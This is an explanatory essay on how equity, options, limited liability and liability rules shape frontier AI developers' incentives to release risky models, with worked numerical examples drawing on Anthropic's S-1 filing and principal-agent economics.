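# Incentives of AI developers whose returns are correlated with the risks they take

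## What it means for returns to depend on one's own risks

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have to decide how large a model to train, how long to test it and when to release it without being certain of the results. Many of the people who make these decisions own part of the company, so their wealth rises or falls with how well a release goes. That stake could make them more careful, because they lose money when they make mistakes, or bolder, because they collect the gains while much of the harm falls on other people.

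A person has *correlated returns* when their income or wealth rises or falls with the outcome of their own risky choices. *Independent returns* stay the same however those choices turn out. A fixed salary is the usual example, but only an approximate one, because a bankrupt employer stops paying it. A pensioner whose fund holds technology shares also gains and loses with the AI industry, but these returns are not correlated in this sense because the pensioner makes none of the industry's decisions.

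### The people who decide

In economics, a *principal* engages an *agent* to perform some service and gives the agent some authority to make decisions. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) gave the terms this standard meaning. The agent's interests may differ from the principal's, so the principal looks for a contract that brings them closer together. One familiar contract pays the agent in equity, meaning ownership shares or rights to receive them.

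A large AI developer has several of these relations in a chain. Investors provide money and elect directors, directors appoint and supervise executives, and executives direct the employees who train and test the models. Founders often hold several of these roles at once. *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (The Tech Portal, 2026) describes the arrangement at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on its first day on the stock market. Seven co-founders together hold a single special share with 50.1 percent of the vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors.

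Neither the founders' special share nor the trust's share carries any economic rights, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it first sells stock to the public. This changes little for the founders, because they own other shares that do carry economic rights. But Anthropic intends the trustees to be "financially disinterested", which would give them a say in who runs the company and returns that don't depend on the risks it takes.

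Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh shareholders' interests alongside a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. This duty does not change what a director's own shares would be worth after an accident.

Employees have less say over a release than executives do, but some are employed to judge whether a model is dangerous. The online discussion *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* concerns the case for giving these employees independent returns, since an evaluator who holds shares could lose money by raising an alarm.

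### What can go wrong

Commercial failure is the most ordinary danger. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026. Its revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so slower growth than expected could leave it short of cash and raise the risk of default. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* lists this among the main dangers in the filing. The losses from such a failure fall mostly on shareholders, lenders, suppliers and staff, who chose to deal with the company and could ask for better terms in view of the risk.

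An accident or misuse that harms outsiders is different, because the victims made no such choice. In one incident from the filing, according to NDTV Profit, Anthropic detected in September 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to break into roughly 30 targets around the world. A few of the attempts succeeded. Economists call damage *external harm* when it falls on people outside a company and nobody charges the company for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this as a market failure that is worst when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source, because companies then have less reason to pay for safety.

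A catastrophe would harm everyone, including the developer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned prospective shareholders of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. The usual theory of external harm does not quite fit this case. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a theoretical paper on the race to build human-level AI, contrasts the conventional setting, where a third party bears all the harm from a decision, with this one, where the danger strikes all the competitors equally.

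The form of pay also matters less as the disaster grows. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi compares Anthropic's shares with its bonds and notes that the two perform identically if the company's technology kills everyone. A salaried engineer would die along with a founder who held billions in shares, because independent returns protect only a person's income from the results of a decision.

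One release can carry all of these dangers at once, and the decision-maker bears a different part of the loss in each.

### A release decision in numbers

Suppose a company is worth 100 and will still be worth 100 if it waits and keeps testing its new model. If it releases the model now, there is a 90 percent chance that its value rises to 150 and a 10 percent chance of an accident that leaves it worth 0 and does 1,000 of harm to others. The expected change from releasing now is the average of the changes in these two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

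In this example, an employee's fixed salary continues whether the release succeeds or fails, so the expected change in their pay is 0. The salary gives them no reason to hurry the release, but also no reason to be cautious and delay it. Whether they favor hurrying or delaying it will depend on conscience, ambition or fear for their own safety.

Owners who can lose only their stake gain 50 in the good case and lose 100 in the bad one:

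0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = 45 − 10 = +35

Owners who must pay for all the harm lose their 100 and a further 1,000 after an accident:

0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × (100 + 1,000) = 45 − 110 = −65

| Decision-maker | Release succeeds (90%) | Accident (10%) | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried employee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Owners who can lose only their stake | +50 | −100 | +35 |
| Owners who must pay for all harm | +50 | −1,100 | −65 |
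| Society as a whole | +50 | −1,100 | −65 |

Society's result is the sum of the owners' and the outsiders' results, so it equals the result for owners who pay for everything. A founder with a tenth of the shares and no further liability has an expected gain of 3.5, a tenth of what the owners gain as a group, and so has the same preference as they do.

The *loss share* is the fraction of the total harm from a failed gamble that the decision-maker bears. The accident causes a total harm of 1,100. Owners who can lose only their stake bear 100 of it, a loss share of about 9 percent, and the founder with a tenth of the shares bears 10, or less than 1 percent. Yet the owners together receive all the gain if the gamble succeeds.

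Owners who can lose only their stake do better on average by releasing than by waiting, as long as the chance of an accident is below one in three. For society as a whole, releasing is better only if the chance is below about 4.3 percent. If the chance is between those two figures, a release on average benefits the owners but leaves society worse off.

These calculations leave out two things that could change the answer. One is *risk aversion*: many people prefer a certain sum to a gamble with the same average payoff. A risk-averse owner would rather have 135 for certain than release and have a company worth 135 on average, but will still release unless the gamble seems worth less than the 100 that waiting guarantees. An employee whose savings are all in the company's shares is more likely to value the gamble that low than an investor with many other holdings. However, this risk aversion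 applies only to the owner's own 100, not to the 1,000 that outsiders lose.

The example also omits the benefit that a successful release brings to customers and the public beyond what the company earns. If that benefit exceeded about 72, society too would be better off on average with the release. Whether real releases resemble the example therefore depends on the size of such benefits as well as the size of the danger.

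### Outcomes, company value and other people's losses

The phrase "a stake in the outcome" is often used for three different relations, which can occur separately. Pay can depend on a particular outcome, as when a manager receives a bonus only if a new model reaches a sales target. Such a bonus hardly tracks the company's value, since the manager keeps it even if the shares collapse a year later. Pay can also move with the company's value, as the worth of a share does. Finally, pay can move with other people's losses, so that the decision-maker becomes poorer with each further unit of harm that outsiders suffer. The worth of a share depends on outcomes too, but it may have almost no connection with what outsiders lose.

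If the external harm in the release example were 10,000 instead of 1,000, society's expected result would fall from −65 to −965, but the owners who can lose only their stake would still expect to gain 35.

Share prices do fall when companies hurt outsiders, because of fines, lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. Studies of environmental violations give some idea of how far. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, compared the market value that companies lost after breaking environmental rules with their fines, damage awards and clean-up costs. The losses in value were statistically significant but only about as large as the legal penalties, so customers and business partners added little punishment of their own. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and confirmed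 the result. In more recent data, they found smaller falls in share prices and, again, no significant reputational penalty on average. Legal penalties had grown in absolute terms but shrunk relative to the companies' value.

If AI follows the same pattern, a developer's shareholders will bear outsiders' losses mainly to the extent that courts and regulators make the developer pay. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes the mandatory standards, enforcement and liability rules of other dangerous industries as nascent or absent in AI. Reputation could matter more in AI than it did in the environmental cases, though. People who live beside a polluted river are seldom the factory's customers, but a bank that reads about an AI agent breaking into another company may well reconsider its own contract with the agent's developer.

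A company's share price can also fall because of harm the company did not cause. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry. Shareholders of careful companies would then bear some of the losses from a careless company's accident, so the careless company's own shareholders would not bear even the industry's losses in full.

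### Why correlation leaves the direction open

Both groups of owners in the release example have correlated returns, but one group gains on average by releasing and the other by waiting. Even a perfect correlation may not make owners careful. After a release, either the company is worth 150 and outsiders are unharmed, or it is worth 0 and outsiders have lost 1,000. The company's value and the outsiders' fortunes then have a correlation coefficient of 1, yet the owners who can lose only their stake still do best by releasing. A correlation coefficient measures how reliably two quantities move together. It doesn't measure how large one movement is relative to the other, and the decision depends on that relative size.

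What settles the direction is the loss share, whether the loss has a floor, and what rivals do.

A dangerous choice can be attractive even to someone who cares about the people at risk, if that person would bear only a small share of the loss. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) describes a person who must either deploy the largest model yet or try to call the project off, and who thinks there is a 1 percent chance that this model is the dangerous one. The person values the future of humanity a great deal, but less than ten times as much as their own career. A 1 percent chance of losing that future therefore matters less to them than losing a tenth of their career, so they will go ahead if they expect stopping the project to set their career back by more than that. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the same imbalance in companies,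 which keep the private gains of frontier development but do not account for the costs of catastrophic risk when they decide to release and scale up.

A floor is a point beyond which the decision-maker's losses stop growing while the harm continues to grow. Limited liability sets one for shareholders, who can lose only what they invested. This is why the owners' result stays at +35 when the accident becomes ten times as bad. Insurance could in principle pay the victims what the company cannot, but CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic's warning that even the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

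The release example assumes that a company that waits keeps its 100, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Competition can also make restraint seem pointless. AI Impacts observes that people see less harm in taking a dangerous step if they expect others to take it anyway. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, and finds that above a certain market size firms keep racing even though reaching the goal has negative expected value. In the release example, if a rival is ready to launch an equally dangerous model, a company that waits may lose part of its 100 without preventing the accident.

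## How sharing gains and losses can make an agent more careful

An old remedy for managers who gamble with other people's money is to make them invest some of their own. Economists have worked out when this should succeed, mostly using models of contracts in which the principal cannot see what the agent does. Usually the agent in these models chooses only how hard to work. The argument that sharing gains and losses makes agents more careful requires a model in which the agent also chooses how much risk to take.

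### The standard problem: hidden effort

In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmstrom (1979) built on work by James Mirrlees to set out the problem in what became its standard form. An agent takes an action, such as working harder, that the principal cannot observe. The payoff depends on the action and on chance. The principal and agent can both observe the payoff, so the principal can base pay on it but not on the action. The agent dislikes effort, is risk-averse, and accepts the job only if it is at least as good as the alternatives.

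A risk-neutral principal who could see the agent's effort would demand the right amount, pay a fixed wage and bear all the risk herself. When effort is hidden, a fixed wage gives the agent no reason to make any, so pay has to vary with the payoff. This exposes the agent to risk that the principal is better able to bear. In one of Holmstrom's examples, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine runs on average before it breaks down. If the owner can watch him, he supplies an effort of 1 for a fixed wage. If she can't, the best contract pays him more the longer the machine runs, his effort falls to ½, and their combined welfare is a quarter lower.

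The same reasoning explains why accident insurance has a deductible, which makes the insured person pay the first part of a loss. Full cover would leave drivers with no financial reason to be careful. Holmstrom shows that if the insurer is risk-neutral and care affects only the chance of an accident, not its size, the best policy has a flat deductible and covers everything above it. This is because the size of the damage gives no further evidence of how carefully the person drove.

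An agent that bears only part of a loss can therefore still have good reason to be careful, if that part is large enough. In the release example, the owners' loss of 100 works like a deductible on a total loss of 1,100. With a 10 percent chance of an accident and an expected gain of 45 from success, the owners would do better on average by waiting only if the deductible exceeded 450.

### Letting the agent choose the risk

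Most later models covered only hidden effort. Cvitanić, Possamaï and Touzi (2014), in *Moral Hazard in Dynamic Risk Management*, observe that in virtually all models where output evolves continuously, the agent controls its average growth but not its variability. If there is only one source of risk, a principal who watches output continuously can infer how much risk the agent is taking by measuring how much output fluctuates. With several sources, she can infer the total risk but not how the agent has divided it among them. An AI developer's total risk would be hard to judge too, because the danger of a rare accident may not show in the company's results until the accident happens.

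Suppose the agent's pay is a + b·x, where x is the project's result, a is a fixed sum and b is the agent's share of the result. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016), a Nobel Prize lecture, gives a reason to use this straight-line form. A salesperson who gets a bonus for reaching a monthly target may hold back sales once the target is met or out of reach, but one on a constant commission has the same reason to make the next sale whatever has happened so far.

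Let r be the level of risk. Each unit of risk adds k to the mean of the project's result x and s to its standard deviation, which measures how widely results spread around the mean. The result therefore has mean kr and variance (the standard deviation squared) s²r². The agent receives only the share b of the result, so the agent's pay has mean a + bkr and variance b²s²r².

Because the agent is risk-averse, this pay is worth its average minus a deduction for risk. Under the usual assumptions of this model, namely normally distributed results and a risk aversion ρ that does not change with wealth, the deduction is half of ρ times the variance. The agent therefore chooses r to maximize

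a + bkr − ½ρb²s²r²

The average gain grows in proportion to r, while the deduction grows with its square, so beyond some point more risk makes the agent worse off. At that point one more unit of risk adds as much to the deduction as to the average:

bk = ρb²s²r, and so r* = k/(ρbs²)

The agent's share b is in the denominator, so doubling it halves the risk the agent chooses. For example, suppose each unit of risk adds $1 million to the project's average result and $5 million to its standard deviation, and ρ is 0.4 per million dollars.

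| Agent's share | Risk chosen | Project: average gain | Project: standard deviation | Agent: average gain | Agent: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | $10 million | $50 million | $0.1 million | $0.5 million |
| 2% | 5 | $5 million | $25 million | $0.1 million | $0.5 million |
| 10% | 1 | $1 million | $5 million | $0.1 million | $0.5 million |

The agent's own gains and losses stay the same whatever its share. This is because the agent wants to carry a certain amount of personal risk, and it adjusts the size of the project's gamble until its share exposes it to that amount.

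Gómez and Sharma (2003), in *Portfolio delegation under short-selling constraints*, find the same pattern for a fund manager, whose holding of a risky asset is inversely proportional to the product of the manager's share and risk aversion. They also explain why earlier papers found that a larger share doesn't make the manager work harder at researching the asset. The manager can cancel the larger share's effect by holding less of the asset. If the fund limits how large a position the manager may take, the manager can no longer cancel the incentive completely, and a larger share does bring more effort.

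At b = 0 the formula no longer applies. The agent's pay is a whatever the risk, so the agent is indifferent to risk, like the salaried employee in the release example. With a share of 0.01 percent, however, the agent in the table would choose a risk of 1,000, or a project with a standard deviation of $5 billion. In this model a very small share is more dangerous than a large one, and possibly more dangerous than none, depending on what else influences a salaried agent.

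The principal may not want a very careful agent. If the principal is risk-averse too, both prefer the same level of risk only when the agent's share of the result equals the principal's risk aversion divided by the sum of the two risk aversions. An agent who is twice as risk-averse as the principal should then get a third. With a larger share, the agent would take less risk than the principal wants. An investor with money in hundreds of companies is close to risk-neutral about any one of them, and may see a founder's caution as a problem.

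### When the result fails

The formula assumes that the agent shares losses as well as gains and is risk-averse, and that any harm shows up in x.

Suppose a project gains or loses $10 million with equal chances, and the agent receives 10 percent of any gain but pays nothing toward a loss. The agent gets either $1 million or nothing. Doubling the gamble changes this to $2 million or nothing, which is at least as good in both cases, so even a very risk-averse agent will prefer it. Stock options likewise reward gains without penalizing losses. Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2020), in *Optimal contracts with a risk-taking agent*, ask how to pay an agent who can make output riskier without changing its average. Pay deters the agent from doing this only if each further unit of output adds no more to the agent's satisfaction than the one before. When the agent is risk-neutral and has limited liability,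 they find that the employer profits most from pay that rises in a straight line with output.

If the agent is not risk-averse, ρ is zero and the deduction for risk disappears. This leaves a + bkr, which keeps rising with r as long as the project gains on average. The agent then takes as much risk as possible, and a 10 percent share restrains them no more than a 1 percent share. Risk neutrality is harmless when the problem is hidden effort because, as Holmström notes in his lecture, the principal can let a risk-neutral agent keep the whole result in return for a fixed fee, and the agent will then choose the right effort. But if the agent chooses how much risk to take, the same arrangement gives them no reason to turn down any gamble with a positive average return.

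x leaves out harm to outsiders unless someone charges the company for it. Suppose each unit of risk in the table also does an average of $3 million of harm to outsiders. Society then loses a net $2 million per unit on average, so the right amount of risk is zero. The agent with a 1 percent share still chooses 10 units, which do an average of $30 million of harm, and the agent with a 10 percent share still chooses 1, which does $3 million. The larger share reduces the harm only because the agent dislikes swings in their own pay.

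Charging the company for part of the harm makes the agent's caution depend on how much harm the company does. If the company had to pay a third of the $3 million, each unit of risk would cost it $1 million on average and bring in $1 million, so no risk-averse agent with a share, however small, would take any risk. Without such a charge, the caution that comes from risk aversion depends on how variable the company's results are, so it would do almost nothing to discourage a project with steady profits and large external harm.

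### The founder with everything in the company

Most founders cannot spread their wealth as an investor can, so they are the most likely to be cautious in this way. In the earlier release example, suppose the founder owns the whole company, worth 100, and nothing else. Releasing the model has a 90 percent chance of making the company worth 150 and a 10 percent chance of making it worth 0.

Suppose also that the founder has *logarithmic utility*, a common assumption under which every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction. Every halving then takes away that same amount, and because wealth would have to halve endlessly to reach zero, no gain can make up for a chance of losing everything. The founder therefore waits, and would do so even if the chance of an accident were one in a million.

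Now give the founder some outside wealth w, which the accident does not touch. The founder releases if

0.9 × ln(150 + w) + 0.1 × ln(w) > ln(100 + w)

and this holds once w is above about 3. The table gives the certain value of the company that the founder would consider just as good as the gamble. The founder releases if it exceeds the 100 that waiting guarantees.

| Founder's outside wealth | Value the founder puts on releasing | Choice |
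|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Wait |
| 1 | 90 | Wait |
| 3 | 100.3 | Release |
| 10 | 111 | Release |
| 100 | 128 | Release |
| 1,000 | 134 | Release |

A risk-neutral owner would value the release at 135, its average. A founder with outside wealth ten times the value of the company would value the release within 1 of that, because even the worst outcome takes away less than a tenth of everything they own. This depends on the size of the outside wealth relative to the stake, not on total wealth, so a founder with $10 billion in the company and nothing elsewhere is in the top row of the table.

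Selling shares has the same effect as having savings. Suppose the founder with no outside wealth sells 3 percent of the company for 3. If the release succeeds, the founder has 148.5, and if it fails, 3. Under logarithmic utility, this gamble is worth slightly more than 100, so the founder now releases. If the founder sold 20 percent instead, the gamble would be worth about 115. The sale reduces the founder's share of both gains and losses, but it also removes the possibility of ruin, which was the only thing stopping the founder from releasing.

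Broughman and Wansley (2023), in *Risk-Seeking Governance*, argue that venture capitalists, who fund young companies in the hope that a few will become very valuable, use this effect on purpose. Founders are reluctant to gamble because they cannot diversify the risk of their own firm. Investors offer them an implicit bargain in which founders who pursue high-risk strategies can expect to sell some shares early when the company grows, keep their jobs when it struggles and be protected if it fails. Broughman and Wansley add that people outside the bargain, including society at large, bear risk without compensation.

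How much outside wealth it takes depends heavily on how risk-averse the founder is. For a more cautious founder, whose satisfaction is a constant minus 1/wealth rather than the logarithm of wealth, the threshold in the release example rises from about 3 to about 43. The top row is also an extreme case, because a founder who could earn a good salary elsewhere after a collapse has something like outside wealth even with no savings.

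An exposed founder's caution is also not aimed at the right dangers, because the founder doesn't consider the harm to outsiders. If the chance of an accident were 1 percent, society would gain 38.5 on average from the release, but the founder with no outside wealth would still refuse.

### Safety work that pay does not measure

So far the agent has made one choice about risk. In practice, the danger of a release also depends on how much time people spend testing the model, fixing the problems they find and preparing for misuse. This work takes time away from products and sales.

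In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied agents who divide their effort among several tasks, some of them hard to measure. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Teachers paid this way might work harder, but they might spend that effort drilling the basic skills that the tests measure and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

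In one version of the model, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail, and a job done without attention to detail is worthless. The builder is willing to do some work for a fixed wage and does not mind how it is divided between speed and detail, so the homeowner can ask for a sensible mixture. Any bonus for speed makes the builder put all their effort into speed. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the builder is risk-neutral and the homeowner can measure speed accurately.

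When the tasks compete only partly, the right bonus for measured work depends on the value of the work it displaces. Suppose an extra hour on sales is worth 1 to an AI developer and an extra hour on safety is worth 2. If each extra hour on sales takes half an hour from safety, the company gains 1 and loses 1, so it should pay no bonus for sales. If it takes less than half an hour, some bonus is worthwhile, but a smaller one than the value of the sales alone would justify. The company can encourage safety work by rewarding it directly or by weakening the rewards for work that competes with it. If it cannot measure safety work, it can only weaken the competing rewards.

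Holmström's lecture applies this to two corporate disasters. Wells Fargo measured its branch managers' performance daily and pressed them to sell more products to each customer. Some opened accounts that customers did not know about. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million but led to $185 million in penalties and, in Holmström's view, a far larger loss of reputation. The other case, the BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, is closer to AI safety. BP had encouraged its exploration arm to be more aggressive, and Holmström thinks that pushing hard for measurable results compromised safety. People under pressure will put off repairing a backup system because a slight delay seems to carry little risk at the time. He notes that there are many explanations of the spill and that this was likely one cause among several.

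Shares are a broader incentive than a bonus on revenue, since their price should also reflect the company's reputation and future prospects. Holmstrom and Milgrom compare an employee, who uses the firm's assets, with a contractor, who owns them. An employee with a strong bonus for output may neglect the assets, so a fixed wage is best. A contractor bears any fall in the assets' value and might even be too cautious with them, so strong rewards for output do less damage. Fast-food chains fit this pattern, since franchisees keep at least 90 percent of their sales while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit incentives. On this reasoning, an executive with a large shareholding is less likely than one with only a sales bonus to ruin the company's reputation for the sake of a good quarter. The shareholding discourages only harm that the share price reflects,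 and it does so less if the executive can sell before the harm comes to light. Holmström calls the speed with which executives could sell their incentive options in the 1990s "clearly unsound".

Safety work may also raise revenue. A bank, for example, will pay more for an AI agent that does not leak its data. Holmström's lecture models this with a single measure, such as revenue, that responds more strongly to one activity than to another. Suppose an hour of product work adds 1 to revenue and an hour of safety work adds 0.2. If the two do not compete for anyone's time, a stronger reward for revenue increases both, and the company gets more safety work than it would from a fixed wage. If they compete for the same hours, every hour goes to product work, because it adds five times as much revenue.

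The reply is therefore strongest where the same work serves both safety and profit, as when testing makes a model more reliable and so easier to sell, or where customers suffer from the failure. A customer whose files an AI agent deletes will notice at once and may cancel the contract. But a safeguard that stops a criminal from using the model against a third party protects someone who may not be a customer, and it can reduce the developer's revenue if it also blocks legitimate requests.

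## How a floor under losses can make an agent bolder

An owner who keeps the gains from a gamble but bears only part of its losses can profit even if the gamble loses money on average. Jensen and Meckling made this point about companies funded mostly by debt, and compared the owners to a poker player who bets borrowed money and can lose only a small stake of their own. They thought nobody would lend $100 million to a firm in which the entrepreneur had invested $10,000, because the entrepreneur would favor projects with a small chance of an enormous payoff.

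### Gambling with lenders' money

They compare two projects that cost the same. Suppose a company owes its lenders 80, due in a year. Project A will make the company worth 100 for certain. Project B will make it worth 140 or 40 with equal chances, an average of 90.

| | Company's value | Lenders receive | Owner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Project B succeeds | 140 | 80 | 60 |
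| Project B fails | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Project B on average | 90 | 60 | 30 |

The owner does better with B, although it is worth 10 less in total, because it costs the lenders 20.

The owner keeps nothing if the company is worth 80 or less, and keeps everything above 80 if it is worth more. On a graph, this is a flat line that bends upward at 80. Economists call a payoff that bends upward *convex*. An agent with a convex payoff never loses on average when results become more spread out around the same mean, and gains if the spread crosses the bend. If B made the company worth 150 or 50, it would average 100, as A does, but the owner would get 35 on average instead of 20.

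Lenders can anticipate this. If they expect the owner to choose B, they will pay only 60 today for the promise of 80 (leaving interest aside). The owner then gets 60 at the start and an average of 30 later, or 90 in all. An owner who could convince the lenders that the company would choose A would get 80 and then 20, or 100 in all. The owner therefore bears the cost of the temptation and would pay up to 10 to be rid of it. Loan contracts that limit dividends and further borrowing help, as do independent auditors. But Jensen and Meckling doubt that contracts can remove the problem, since lenders who wanted to control the riskiness of every project would almost have to run the company themselves.

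Unlike a lender, the potential victims of an AI accident cannot charge the developer for the risk it takes, so the developer's owners don't pay for that risk in advance.

Debt can also discourage spending on safety. Jensen and Meckling cite Stewart Myers's argument that a company with debts may turn down profitable projects if its lenders would receive the benefit. Suppose a company owes 80 and is on course to be worth 60. A safety improvement that cost the owner 5 and raised the company's value to 70 would be worth making, but the lenders would get the whole gain of 10. Long purchase contracts, such as Anthropic's for computing, can have the same effect as loans, because suppliers also go unpaid if the company fails.

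It is less clear how often this matters. The economists Eugene Fama and Merton Miller thought such conflicts were probably unimportant in practice, since most investments that make a company more valuable also make its debts safer. Jensen and Meckling replied that evidence would have to settle the question.

### Stock options

A *stock option* is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike price. When it expires, it is worth the share price minus the strike price, or nothing if the share price is lower. Its holder is therefore in the same position as the owner of the indebted company, with the strike price in place of the debt.

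Suppose the chance of an accident in the release example is 40 percent instead of 10 percent. If the company releases the model now, it has a 60 percent chance of being worth 150 and a 40 percent chance of being worth 0. If it waits, it stays at 100. The table shows what different holdings would be worth, scaled up to the whole company.

| Holding | Wait | Release succeeds | Accident | Release on average | Better choice |
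|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 100 | 150 | 0 | 90 | Wait |
| Options with a strike price of 25 | 75 | 125 | 0 | 75 | Either |
| Options with a strike price of 50 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 60 | Release |
| Options with a strike price of 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 30 | Release |

With a strike price of 100, the holder gets nothing by waiting and so would release the model even if the chance of an accident were 99 percent. With a strike price below 25, the holder waits, as a shareholder would. Early employees whose strike price is far below the company's current value therefore have nearly the same incentives as shareholders. New employees whose strike price is close to the current value have the most to gain from a gamble.

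The table assumes that the options are about to expire. If they have several years to run, waiting is worth more than the table shows, because the company may grow in the meantime. The holder of an option with a strike price of 100 would wait if the chance of that growth were worth more than 30.

Executives often hold shares as well as options. An executive with one option at a strike price of 100 for every share gets an average of 120 per share from a release and 100 from waiting, so they prefer the release. With one option for every four shares, they get an average of 97.5 per share from a release, so they prefer to wait. The two choices are equally good at one option for every three shares.

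### Options and risk-averse holders

*Do stock options overcome managerial risk aversion?* recounts that Jensen and Meckling proposed giving options to executives who take less risk than shareholders would like. The table above suggests that this works, but it leaves out risk aversion, and options can make their holder's wealth vary more.

Carpenter (2000), in *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?*, worked out the best investment policy for a risk-averse manager paid with an option on the assets he controls. This manager sometimes chooses less volatility than he would if the assets were his own. Giving him more options makes him reduce volatility further.

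Suppose, for example, that an executive has no savings and, like the founder considered earlier, has logarithmic utility. The executive holds either a tenth of the company's shares or options on a fifth of the company with a strike price of 50. With the company worth 100, the shares are worth 10, and so are the options if the executive exercises them today. A new project would move the company's value to 130 or 80 with equal probability.

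| Holding | Without the project | Project succeeds | Project fails | Certain sum as good as the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 10 | 13 | 8 | 10.2 |
| Options | 10 | 16 | 6 | 9.8 |

The executive accepts the project when paid in shares and refuses it when paid in options. The company's value stays above the strike price in both cases, so the floor under the options never limits the executive's losses. The options only double the executive's exposure to the company, just as a larger share of the result did in the model of hidden risk-taking.

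The same options can make an executive less careful about an accident that destroys the company, even though they make the executive more careful about ordinary changes in its value. In the original release example, with a 10 percent chance of an accident, the executive's shares would be worth 15 or nothing and the options 20 or nothing, so the options add to the possible gain without adding to the possible loss. An executive with shares needs savings of about 0.3 before the release becomes attractive, while one with options needs only about 0.02.

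Carpenter's manager also takes more risk as the assets lose value. As their value approaches zero, the volatility he chooses grows without limit, because only a huge gain could make his option pay and he has almost nothing left to lose. Options are therefore most likely to encourage gambling in a company that is already in trouble.

Ross (2004) proved more generally, in *Compensation, Incentives, and the Duality of Risk Aversion and Riskiness*, that no pay schedule makes every possible person more willing to take risks. The upward bend in an option's payoff encourages risk-taking. But an option can also magnify the swings in its holder's wealth, and a valuable grant can make the holder rich enough to feel differently about risk. The net effect depends on the person and the gamble.

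Options are most likely to make their holder bolder if the share price is near or below the strike price, the gamble could move the price across it, and the holder has other wealth or little aversion to risk. They are most likely to make a risk-averse person more cautious if that person has few savings and options that are already valuable, and the gamble is too small to make those options worthless. Shue and Townsend, who studied how option grants affect chief executives, therefore call the overall effect "theoretically ambiguous" for those who are risk-averse.

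### Harm beyond what a company owns

Limited liability protects shareholders from claims by the people their company injures, as well as by its lenders. Lawyers call a person or company *judgment-proof* if they cannot pay all the damages a court might order. Shavell (1986) observes in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. An electric utility with assets of $100 million might therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

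In the original release example, the owners expect to gain 35 if they pay for none of the external harm. With a 10 percent chance of an accident, each unit of harm they had to pay for would lower their expected gain by 0.1. They would therefore wait only if they had to pay for at least 350 of the 1,000 in harm. But the company had only 100 to begin with, and an accident would destroy that, so even a court award of the full 1,000 to the victims would not change the owners' decision.

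A larger company might decide differently. Suppose a company worth 1,000 could release the same model for the same gain of 50, and would have to pay for the harm. An accident would now cost its owners the whole 1,000:

0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 45 − 100 = −55

These owners would wait. By this reasoning, liability deters a rich technology company more than a start-up with an equally dangerous model, unless the rich company also has much more to gain. The difference matters less for the worst accidents, because a company worth 1,000 can lose only 1,000, whether it causes 1,000 of harm or 100,000.

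Shavell distinguishes two mistakes that a judgment-proof company can make. It may take up an activity it should avoid, as the owners in the original example do, or it may take too little care in a worthwhile one. To illustrate the second mistake, suppose the owners can spend *x* on testing the model before release, which cuts the chance of an accident from 10 percent to 10/(1 + *x*) percent. An accident costs the owners the 150 that a successful release would have brought them, and costs society 1,150. The owners choose the amount of testing that minimizes the sum of its cost and their expected loss.

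| | Spending on testing | Chance of an accident | Society's expected gain from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners can lose only their stake | 2.9 | 2.6% | +17 |
| Owners must pay for all harm | 9.7 | 0.9% | +30 |

Testing is so effective in this example that the release benefits society in both cases, but owners with a floor under their losses do less than a third of the testing they should. If the external harm were 10,000, they would still spend 2.9 on testing, even though no amount of testing would make the release worthwhile for society.

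The shortage of care also depends on the legal rule. Under *strict liability*, a firm pays for any accident it causes. Under a *negligence* rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose a firm with $30,000 could do $100,000 of harm, and a $2,000 precaution would cut the chance of an accident from 10 percent to 5 percent. The precaution is worth taking because it prevents $5,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, it saves the firm only 5 percent of $30,000, or $1,500, which is less than it costs, so the firm skips it. Under a negligence rule that requires the precaution, taking it frees the firm from liability and saves it 10 percent of $30,000, or $3,000, so the firm takes it.

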